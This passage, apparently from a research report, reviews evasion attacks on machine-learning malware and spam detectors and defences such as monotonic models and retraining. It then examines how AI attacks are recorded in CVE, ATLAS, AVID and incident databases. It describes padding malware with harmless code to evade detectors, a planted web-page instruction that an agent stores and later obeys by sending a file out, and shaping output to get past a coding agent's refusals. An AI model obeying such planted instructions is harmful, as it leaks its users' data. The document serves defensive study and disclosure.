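With the EMBER features, the monotonic network was less accurate and easier to evade than the ordinary one. These features include the proportions of different bytes, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes.

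With the 40 features, even the ordinary models resisted nearly every attack. Gimenez and colleagues preferred the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The ordinary network's perfect result is weaker evidence than the monotonic network's because it covers only eight attacks, each limited to one minute. The monotonic network's resistance follows from the proof and holds for any attack that can't lower the feature values.

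The same approach can cover some substitutions. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count of each changes but their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built a system, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. With the EMBER features, 96% of files resisted every attack, and the AUC was 93.0%. ERDALT's protection is guaranteed only if the examples cover every kind of change an attacker can make.

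### Tests on current Android detectors

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) provide evidence in *More Is Never Less* that added content still defeats most malware detectors. They tested twelve published research detectors for Android apps, the newest from 2026, and several of their own. The data were 224,965 apps uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, then updated it every month using correct labels for the 400 apps it classified with the least confidence.

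The attackers took pieces of code from harmless apps and added up to 100 of them to each malicious app. The table shows how much of the malware that the non-monotonic detectors had caught then got past them, on average:

| What the attacker knew | How the attacker chose the code | Malware that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | At random | 62.3% |
| Verdicts and the type of features | At random, from pieces that added a visible feature | 82.8% |
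| Verdicts, features and scores | AdvDroidZero, a guided search | 61.3% |
| Verdicts, features and scores | EvadeDroid, which keeps a piece only if the score drops | 89.5% |
| Everything | Best piece at each step | 96.4% |

The first row is perhaps the most worrying, because that attacker knew nothing about how the detectors worked. The random pieces this attacker added came from real harmless apps, so they resembled what the detectors had learned to classify as harmless. Adding random dictionary words to spam, by contrast, usually made it easier to catch.

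Herzog and colleagues describe adding one hundred pieces of code as a high-dose stress test. They calculated the effect of each piece on the features instead of building and running every altered app, and they did not test any commercial products. The older attacks they cite include one from 2016, in which researchers added harmless features to evade the classifier that Chrome then used to recognise phishing pages.

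None of the attacks got any malware past the monotonic detectors, but most of these detectors were much worse at ordinary malware detection. Incer and colleagues proposed monotonic decision trees for Windows malware in 2018. Herzog and colleagues report that these trees lost about 13% of their detection rate and that Incer and colleagues accepted this loss in exchange for security. The loss was larger on the Android data, measured by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector of Incer's type scored 23.9%, compared with 38.1% for similar trees without the monotonic constraint.

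Herzog and colleagues' own detector, MalSets, reduces this loss by taking multiple-instance learning further. It treats every feature of an app as a separate instance. A neural network converts each feature *s* into a list of numbers φⱼ(*s*), and for each position *j* the detector keeps only the largest number:

$$f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s \in S} \varphi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Adding a feature can raise the maximum in a position but never lower it. If the strongest feature gives a value of 0.9 there, a thousand added features with lower values change nothing. Since no weight is negative, the score can't fall either. The defence needs both the maximum and the non-negative weights. When the researchers kept the maximum but allowed negative weights, the fully informed attacker got 96.5% of the malware through.

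MalSets can also use features that first appeared after its training, because it processes their names with a general text model. In the test period, 85% of the distinct features had never occurred in the training year. Using these features also makes cases like the banker's invitation rarer. When the detectors were limited to 10,000 features, 32% of malware had a harmless counterpart that any monotonic detector would have to score at least as high. With every feature available, this share was 3%.

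MalSets had an F1 of 38.4%, a fifth lower than the 48.1% for the same design without the constraint. It still did better than ten of the twelve published detectors did without any attack. All these scores are low, partly because the test covers 30 months in which both malware and ordinary apps changed.

### Training on attacked items

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attacked items to a detector's training data without changing the detector's design. Gimenez and colleagues did this with 1,033 altered malware files. Their two best models on the EMBER features then resisted about 95% of attacks, up from 81% and 75%, and were no less accurate. However, the altered files and the test attacks appear to have come from the same software, so the result is weak evidence of resistance to new kinds of attack.

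Jorgensen and colleagues also found that training on padded spam helps a filter catch it. When they added just 10 good words to half of the training spam, logistic regression caught about 32% more of the test spam, half of which had 500 added words. When they added 30 or more words to the training spam, padding made the test spam easier to catch. But the words added to both sets came from the same list. Here too, a spammer who switches to different words regains the advantage until the filter is retrained.

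Herzog and colleagues tested a more realistic version, in which a fully informed attacker altered all new malware and the detectors kept retraining on what arrived. Some attackers stopped as soon as an app got through. More persistent ones kept adding code until the detector was also so confident in its wrong verdict that it wouldn't select the app for an analyst to check. The detectors had these F1 scores:

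| Detector | No attack | Attacker stops when the app passes | Persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| DRMD, a 2026 detector | 43.6% | 32.3% | 34.1% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining made some detectors effective again, but not others. After retraining, the unconstrained version of MalSets did almost as well as MalSets against the first attacker, and considerably better when there were no attacks. A defender who retrains every month and rarely faces persistent attackers might reasonably prefer the unconstrained version. The persistent attacker exploited the way the detector chose apps for labelling, so checking a random sample of the detector's confident verdicts would probably help.

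Frequent retraining can also stop an attack from working, since text that evaded the old model may not evade the new one. Raff and colleagues suggest this as an easy measure but consider retraining every three months slow. Skylight needed only about a week to find its bypass of Cylance. Retraining on incoming items also lets attackers add to the training data, as Nelson and colleagues did against SpamBayes. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that monotonic detectors are vulnerable to this too, because someone could put malicious-looking features into harmless training samples.

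### Hiding scores and adding other checks

Hiding a detector's scores gives attackers less information, but the Android results suggest that this doesn't help much when harmless material is easy to find. Attackers who picked useful code at random, without seeing any scores, still got 82.8% of the malware past detection on average. Hiding scores also can't protect a model that customers install on their own computers.

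Other kinds of checks are more useful because they cover what a monotonic detector can't. An attacker can hide malicious content by packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that a scanner can examine little more than the wrapper until the program runs. Raff and colleagues regard packing as an easier way past antivirus software than any attack on its learned model. Fleshman and colleagues recommend running suspicious programs in an isolated environment and watching them. That takes more time and equipment, and malware can check whether it is in such an environment and, if so, do nothing harmful.

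Fleshman and colleagues also suggested combining an ordinary detector with a monotonic one. The ordinary detector would normally decide, and the monotonic one would take over during an attack. This would avoid most of the lost accuracy, but it would need a reliable sign of an attack. They proposed using the monotonic model's confidence, which they had seen drop during attacks, but did not test the combination.

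### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, who worked on the non-negative networks, later argued with Benaroch and Farris that most organisations don't need such models. Their break-even rule from the previous section, with accuracy *A*, attack share *p* and accuracy loss *z*, comes from counting errors. The ordinary model gets every attack wrong, along with a share 1 − *A* of everything else. The robust model treats attacks like any other input and gets a share 1 − *A* + *z* of all inputs wrong. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

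$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z$$

The left side simplifies to 1 − *A* + *pA*, so the break-even point is

$$z = pA$$

In the earlier example, with 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, *z* is 0.95 percentage points.

None of Fleshman and colleagues' monotonic models comes close to that. MalConv lost 4.7 points, so it would break even only if attacks made up 5% of all inputs. The 2006 spam filter lost 13.9 points and would break even at 14%. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, MalConv's break-even point falls to about 0.5%. The choice therefore depends heavily on the harm and frequency of attacks, which few organisations know.

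The rule also assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and none succeeds against the robust one. Suppose instead that attacks turn a share *s* of the ordinary model's correct verdicts into wrong ones, and a share *r* of the robust model's. The same calculation then gives

$$z = \frac{pA(s-r)}{1-pr}$$

If a third of attacks succeed against the ordinary model and none against the robust one, the acceptable loss for the robust model in the example above is about 0.3 points instead of 0.95. If an attacker packs the malware so that both models miss it, *s* and *r* are equal and the robust model offers no advantage. An organisation that applies the rule to a monotonic detector should therefore count only evasion attempts that add content.

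The assumption of a constant attack rate is harder to correct, because attackers respond to the defence. They may rarely pad malware today because packing it or using stolen passwords is easier. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its other security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option. The current rate would then understate the value of a robust model. But attackers who find that padding no longer works can switch to removing or hiding content, so the robust model may prevent fewer losses than the rule predicts.

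Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's verdicts by hand, which at least gives an upper limit for *p*. For example, if 300 randomly chosen inputs include no attacks, *p* is probably below 1%. The check works only if the reviewers can recognise an attack.

Their rule leaves out the computing needed for training, which they treat as a further argument against robust models. They estimate that robust models need 100 to over 1,000 times as much, but that figure comes from research on adversarial training for images and doesn't apply to every method. Fleshman and colleagues' method only requires setting negative weights to zero during otherwise normal training.

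Raff and colleagues also argue that attacks on models are uncommon and that there are cheaper ways to prevent them than building robust models. Someone with complete knowledge of a company's model has probably already broken into its systems and can do more damage in other ways. Outsiders have to send queries, and a company can make that harder by requiring a credit card or a registered key, or by adding hand-written rules. Raff and colleagues still consider evasion by attackers with limited knowledge realistic, though not poisoning. They advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to consider robust models.

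Raff and colleagues make an exception for products like Cylance's because few of the cheaper measures work for them. The company couldn't limit how many files a buyer tested, and a method found on one copy would work against other customers with the same version. People also try to evade malware detectors every day, so attacks are likely to be frequent as well as costly.

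## How these failures are recorded and how often they occur

Raff and colleagues' rule for deciding whether a robust model is worth using depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. Public catalogues of AI vulnerabilities and incidents can't be used to estimate that share, because they differ in what they count, contain entries copied from one another and depend mostly on what researchers and journalists publish. A few companies have measured attacks in their own traffic, but each measurement covers only one service or one kind of attack.

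### One event in four records

At least four public records cover the 2019 Cylance bypass, in which text from a video game got malware past an antivirus product. CERT/CC treats it as a product vulnerability and calls it a "concatenation bypass". Its note gives the success rates that both sides reported, the date of the patch and advice for people who don't want to rely on the patch alone. CERT/CC last revised the note on 1 August 2019, the day it came out, so it doesn't cover Skylight's later finding that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

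MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes the Cylance attack from the attacker's side in six steps, which begin with the researchers reading Cylance's talks and patents and end with the successful bypass. The last step attributes their success to a second model that overrode the main one, although most of the evidence suggests that the main model was responsible. The steps don't include a success rate or Cylance's repair.

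MITRE has also relabelled the Cylance case. An early version of its catalogue, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added Cylance case study*, introduced the cases as evidence of attacks "in-the-wild" and put this one under the heading "Summary of Incident". The case is now classed as an "Exercise", according to PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which republishes ATLAS data. The new label is more accurate, since neither CERT/CC nor Cylance reported an attack on a customer.

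AVID's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* (2023) describes the attack in one sentence, which repeats the claim of a "universal bypass string" and leaves out Cylance's objection to it. AVID numbers the entry as a vulnerability, gives its class as "ATLAS Case Study" and files it under "Adversarial Example". The developer field is empty, and the deployer field lists two products. The entry includes no success rate or fix. Its first reference is to the ATLAS case, so it records the same event again without a new investigation.

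The AI Incident Database keeps copies of the original accounts, including Skylight's article and the Vice report that called the method a "global bypass", so readers can see both sides of the dispute and how the company's wording changed. BlackBerry (2019) first confirmed a way around "the anti-malware component" of the product. Three days after Skylight's article, it changed this to "one of the anti-malware components". In its first notice, BlackBerry also promised the automatic fix only to customers "running current versions", a condition missing from CERT/CC's note.

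A total across these catalogues would include one week's work by two researchers more than once, as a vulnerability, an exercise and possibly an incident.

### Why CVE fits a learned weakness poorly

CERT/CC's note has "None" in the field for CVE numbers. CVE, which began in 1999, gives each flaw its own number so that vendors, customers and security tools can refer to the same thing. CVE-2023-25661, for example, is a flaw in TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks. An organisation can resolve a flaw of this kind by checking whether it runs an affected version and, if so, installing a newer one.

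Deciding what counts as a single vulnerability is harder when the weakness is learned. Suppose one list of strings gets malware past a detector, and the vendor retrains the model, which now resists that list but not a second one. A catalogue could treat both lists as one vulnerability, which would stay open for as long as the detector relied on text. That entry would be accurate but wouldn't help a customer decide whether to update. The catalogue could instead create an entry for every list, but the number of possible lists is unlimited.

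Version numbers are also an unreliable way to identify the affected software. Cylance, for example, could change the model on its own servers without customers installing anything. CERT/CC identified the affected product by a date, "prior to July 21, 2019", much as the Proofpoint record did.

The severity fields in the note are blank, which leaves a base score of 0. A program that collects scores might treat the bypass as harmless, though a person reading the note can see that nobody filled in the fields.

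Despite these difficulties, a case that involves a learned weakness can get a CVE number. Proofpoint's case has one, although the severity rating covers only the leak.

### The argument against both kinds of reporting

Bieringer and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* that neither of the two established kinds of reporting is adequate for attacks on AI. The first kind records harm. Draft standards for it build on a format from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with 29 fields, such as who was harmed and how. None covers attackers or the weaknesses they could exploit. A report on the Cylance bypass in this format would be nearly empty, because the bypass had no known victim. Harm reporting also has no step for telling the vendor about a weakness before the public.

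The second kind is cybersecurity reporting, including CVE. Bieringer and colleagues point out that its main purpose is to record which vulnerabilities exist, whereas researchers already know that nearly every model can be evaded. They think AI reports should instead record which weaknesses attackers exploit and with what inputs.

They also expect far more incidents, because an attack on a model can consist of a single input, while a software flaw is one bug that the vendor can fix. Companies usually have engineers, lawyers and press officers work together on a conventional disclosure, which they couldn't do for every padded email.

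Attacks are also hard to reproduce, because outsiders can inspect the vulnerable part of a public program, but companies keep their models and training data secret. Bieringer and colleagues suggest finding the underlying cause and demonstrating it on a different, public model, but they concede that this works only if the diagnosis is right. For example, an investigator who trusted the ATLAS account of Cylance would build a second model with an override and demonstrate the wrong weakness.

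Conventional disclosure gives a vendor time to prepare a fix before the flaw is published, but many attacks on models have no reliable fix. Bieringer and colleagues instead propose "disclosure datasets", which are collections of harmful inputs that organisations gather and release in batches. Each vendor could then use the whole collection to strengthen its next model.

They want an independent body to receive and check the reports, and to publish sensitive details only in aggregate. They are wary of giving this job to a national agency, and cite the warning in April 2025 that US government funding for the CVE programme was running out.

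Their comparison of nine existing collections, as of 25 June 2025, shows how little of this is in place:

| Collection | Entries | Covers attacks on AI | Where entries come from | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 4,500 | Among other topics | Papers, media | No |
| AIRD | Over 2,000 | Exclusively | Submissions | Yes |
| huntr | Over 1,500 | No, software flaws | Submissions | Yes |
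| AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 | Among other topics | Papers, media | No |
| Deepfake database | 200 | No, misuse of AI | Media | No |
| AVID | 53 | Among other topics | Papers, media | No |
| LVE | 36 | Among other topics | Papers, media, submissions | Yes |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Among other topics | Anonymous reports | No |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Among other topics | Papers, media | No |

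Of the nine databases, only AIRD is devoted to AI security, and Bieringer and colleagues say it has few incidents despite its 2,000 entries. Six of the nine use media reports, so they tend to miss attacks that journalists don't hear about.

### The case for extending existing systems

Bieringer and colleagues consider existing methods "doomed to fail" for AI. The best argument against this is that a security failure matters because of its result. If a command makes a system leak private data, the system has a vulnerability, whether the command exploited a database or a language model. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe this argument in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* without adopting it.

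CVE already covers some failures of this kind. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists CVE numbers for flaws in products built on language models, including EchoLeak and a weakness in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Vendors can often fix such products without making the model any harder to mislead.

In a recent ATLAS case, Microsoft researchers found a way to extract secrets through Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a software project's automated jobs. They shaped the output to get past both the model's refusals and GitHub's search for leaked secrets. They told Anthropic on 29 April 2026. Six days later, version 2.1.128 blocked the agent from reading the sensitive system files, a fix that a conventional record can describe exactly.

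The CERT/CC note also shows that the older system for disclosing vulnerabilities can handle a weakness in a trained model. Two weeks after Skylight's article, customers had a public description of the problem, both success rates and a warning that the patch might not be enough. Allen Householder, who co-wrote the note, later co-wrote a paper on coordinating AI disclosures. Bieringer and colleagues cite that paper as part of the effort to adapt existing processes. They also acknowledge that vendors can only partly fix some conventional vulnerabilities.

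A separate system would handle mixed cases poorly. Someone would have to split the Proofpoint attack into two records, one for the leaked header and one for the learned weights, and a customer who read only one would miss half the problem.

Judging failures by their results works less well for evasion. A leak of private data is clearly a failure, but every detector misses some malware even when nobody attacks it. A single wrong verdict therefore can't count as a vulnerability, but an easy method that works on most malicious files probably should. Existing catalogues could record such methods if they added the model's date, the threshold, the test files and the success rate. The proposed batches would still make more sense for the thousands of individual inputs that attackers send.

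### What AI companies accept

Researchers also need somewhere to report vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, using lists from the market research firm Gartner. Of these companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and about 40% offered rewards. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, and some of those policies excluded them.

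Piao and colleagues counted how many policies accepted or excluded each type of report:

| Type of report | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a wrong output) | 4 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |

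The 80% acceptance rate for adversarial examples means little because the numbers are small. The number of policies in the sample that explicitly invite such reports, only four, is more informative. Other companies may accept them under general wording, but a researcher couldn't know that in advance.

Companies excluded reports when the model was behaving as expected, the security impact was unclear or nobody could reproduce the result reliably. Two companies, including OpenAI, also excluded problems they couldn't patch directly. These are sensible reasons to refuse a reward for an odd answer from a chatbot. But excluding problems in a detector because they can't be patched directly would leave out the weaknesses that customers most need to know about.

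The study covers policies up to August 2025, and companies were changing them quickly. At least twenty made AI-related changes in 2024, up from seven in 2023.

### Incidents with AI agents

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a scheme for reporting attacks on AI agents, drawing on 23 experts. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can use other software. Its harmful step may come long after the input that caused it, so reconstructing an attack may take more than the one message and verdict that can be enough for a spam filter.

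Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction and saves the instruction in its memory. Weeks later, it follows the instruction and sends a file to a stranger. A record of only the final request would look harmless, so an investigator would also need the web page, the change to the memory and the permissions the agent was using when it sent the file.

Reports under the scheme should therefore include the agent's messages, reasoning, memory, data sources, tools used and any exchanges with other agents. They should also record what the agent had permission to do and what it did, along with how much human approval the design required and how much there was in practice. These details would help in investigating failures of language-model scanners that analysts connect to other tools, since text in a malware file could influence an action several steps later.

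Collecting so much information also creates risks. A compromised agent could alter its logs, and someone could attack a competitor only to make it disclose confidential details in a report. Pustozerova and colleagues call the scheme preliminary and leave open which items should be compulsory.

### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some reports, mainly of harm. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73 has required providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers certain sensitive uses and regulated products. Providers normally report to national authorities, but a provider that also made the system's underlying general-purpose model reports to the EU's AI Office.

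The Digital Omnibus amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. It is unclear how much Article 73 requires before then, because the rules that define high-risk systems are also in Chapter III.

The amendments also appear to postpone the logging rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), since these are in the same chapter. The rules require companies to keep logs for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short for a gradual attack.

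Article 55(1)(c) separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice for such models explains how.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a successful attack that harms nobody does not have to be reported under Article 73. Skylight's bypass would not have qualified, and an ordinary spam filter or antivirus product is probably not a high-risk system anyway. Its maker may have duties under the EU's general cybersecurity laws, but reports under the Act will provide little evidence of how often attackers evade such products.

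### How many attacks the evidence shows

Grosse and colleagues asked for anonymous reports to find cases that companies don't publish. They collected 32 incidents, which appear in Bieringer and colleagues' comparison. Some are ethical failures or ordinary security breaches, so fewer than 32 may be attacks on models. The reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because the people who chose to report are not a random sample of companies. Bieringer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that conventional security incidents are still more common than attacks on AI.

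Apruzzese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. According to Pustozerova and colleagues' summary of the research, attackers much prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software packages to attacks optimised against a particular model. This is good evidence that few criminals calculate the best change to each input, but weaker evidence about evasion in general, because padding a file or cropping an image also takes little effort. Apruzzese's group found such simple changes in about 2% of the uncertain samples it examined from a phishing detector.

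*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest totals for the AI Incident Database, which had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Piao and colleagues had extracted 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024. Most of the growth is probably unrelated to attacks on detectors, since most of the 320 earlier incidents that Piao and colleagues matched to companies in their sample concerned the content that AI systems produced.

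ATLAS has grown faster. In July 2026 its cases were numbered from 0 to 67, so it had at most 68, about twice as many as in June 2025. But many of the cases are tests. Eight of the first eleven describe work by researchers or by security teams attacking their own company.

The other three cases involved real attackers. Someone uploaded the altered ransomware files that misled several antivirus companies, and Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages. In the third case, fraudsters bought people's photographs and personal details on the black market and made the photographs into videos with blinking eyes. A tax system's face recognition accepted the videos, and the fraudsters used the accounts to issue invoices. This was evasion with a clear criminal purpose, and unlike most successful evasion, it was discovered.

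Larger figures are easy to misread. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks from a dataset that carries ATLAS's name. These can't be ATLAS's own cases, because ATLAS has far fewer than 500. They also cite a study of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, but many ATLAS cases are tests, so a "real-world" scenario may not have had a victim.

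### Why few reports do not establish few attacks

A company that finds malware on its computers may never learn that text added to the malware got it past the scanner. The early version of ATLAS warned that machine-learning systems in use had "little to no logging and alerting", which makes it even harder to diagnose the cause later.

Companies that discover an attack have reasons not to report it. A detailed report could expose a secret model or show other attackers what works. Bieringer and colleagues also cite research showing that employees often consider AI security another team's responsibility, so a case may never reach anyone who would report it. Researchers, however, build their careers partly on publishing successful attacks. The catalogues therefore overrepresent demonstrations and probably underrepresent attacks by criminals.

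The expected number of public reports is

$$R = N \times d \times q$$

where *N* is the number of successful attacks, *d* is the share that the victim recognises as attacks on the model, and *q* is the share of those that somebody publishes. If there are 10,000 successful attacks in a year, victims recognise 1% and 1% of those become public, the expected number of reports is one. With 100 attacks and shares of 10%, it is also one.

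Whether silence is informative depends on the product of *d* and *q*, the chance that any one attack leads to a report. The table gives the probability of seeing no reports at all, if each attack has the same chance independently of the others:

| Chance of a report per attack | 100 attacks | 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Practically 0% |

In the first row, an absence of reports is less than three times as likely with few attacks as with many, so it is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. In the second row, an absence of reports practically rules out 10,000 attacks. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is closer to the second row because a victim could hardly miss it, while padded malware that gets past a scanner is closer to the first.

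For the same reason, a rising count does not necessarily mean that attacks are becoming more common. If companies become better at recognising attacks or more willing to publish them, *R* rises even when *N* stays the same. EU rules on aviation safety show that policy can raise *q*. They combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and protect the people who file reports from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI.

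Companies that search their own traffic can avoid much of this problem. Sublime Security counted a few dozen cases of padded emails in one week, while ATLAS had collected only 31 cases of all kinds by June 2025, nearly five years after it began. But Sublime counted attempts, which doesn't show how often evasion succeeds. To estimate that, a company would need people to closely examine a random sample of the items its detector had passed.
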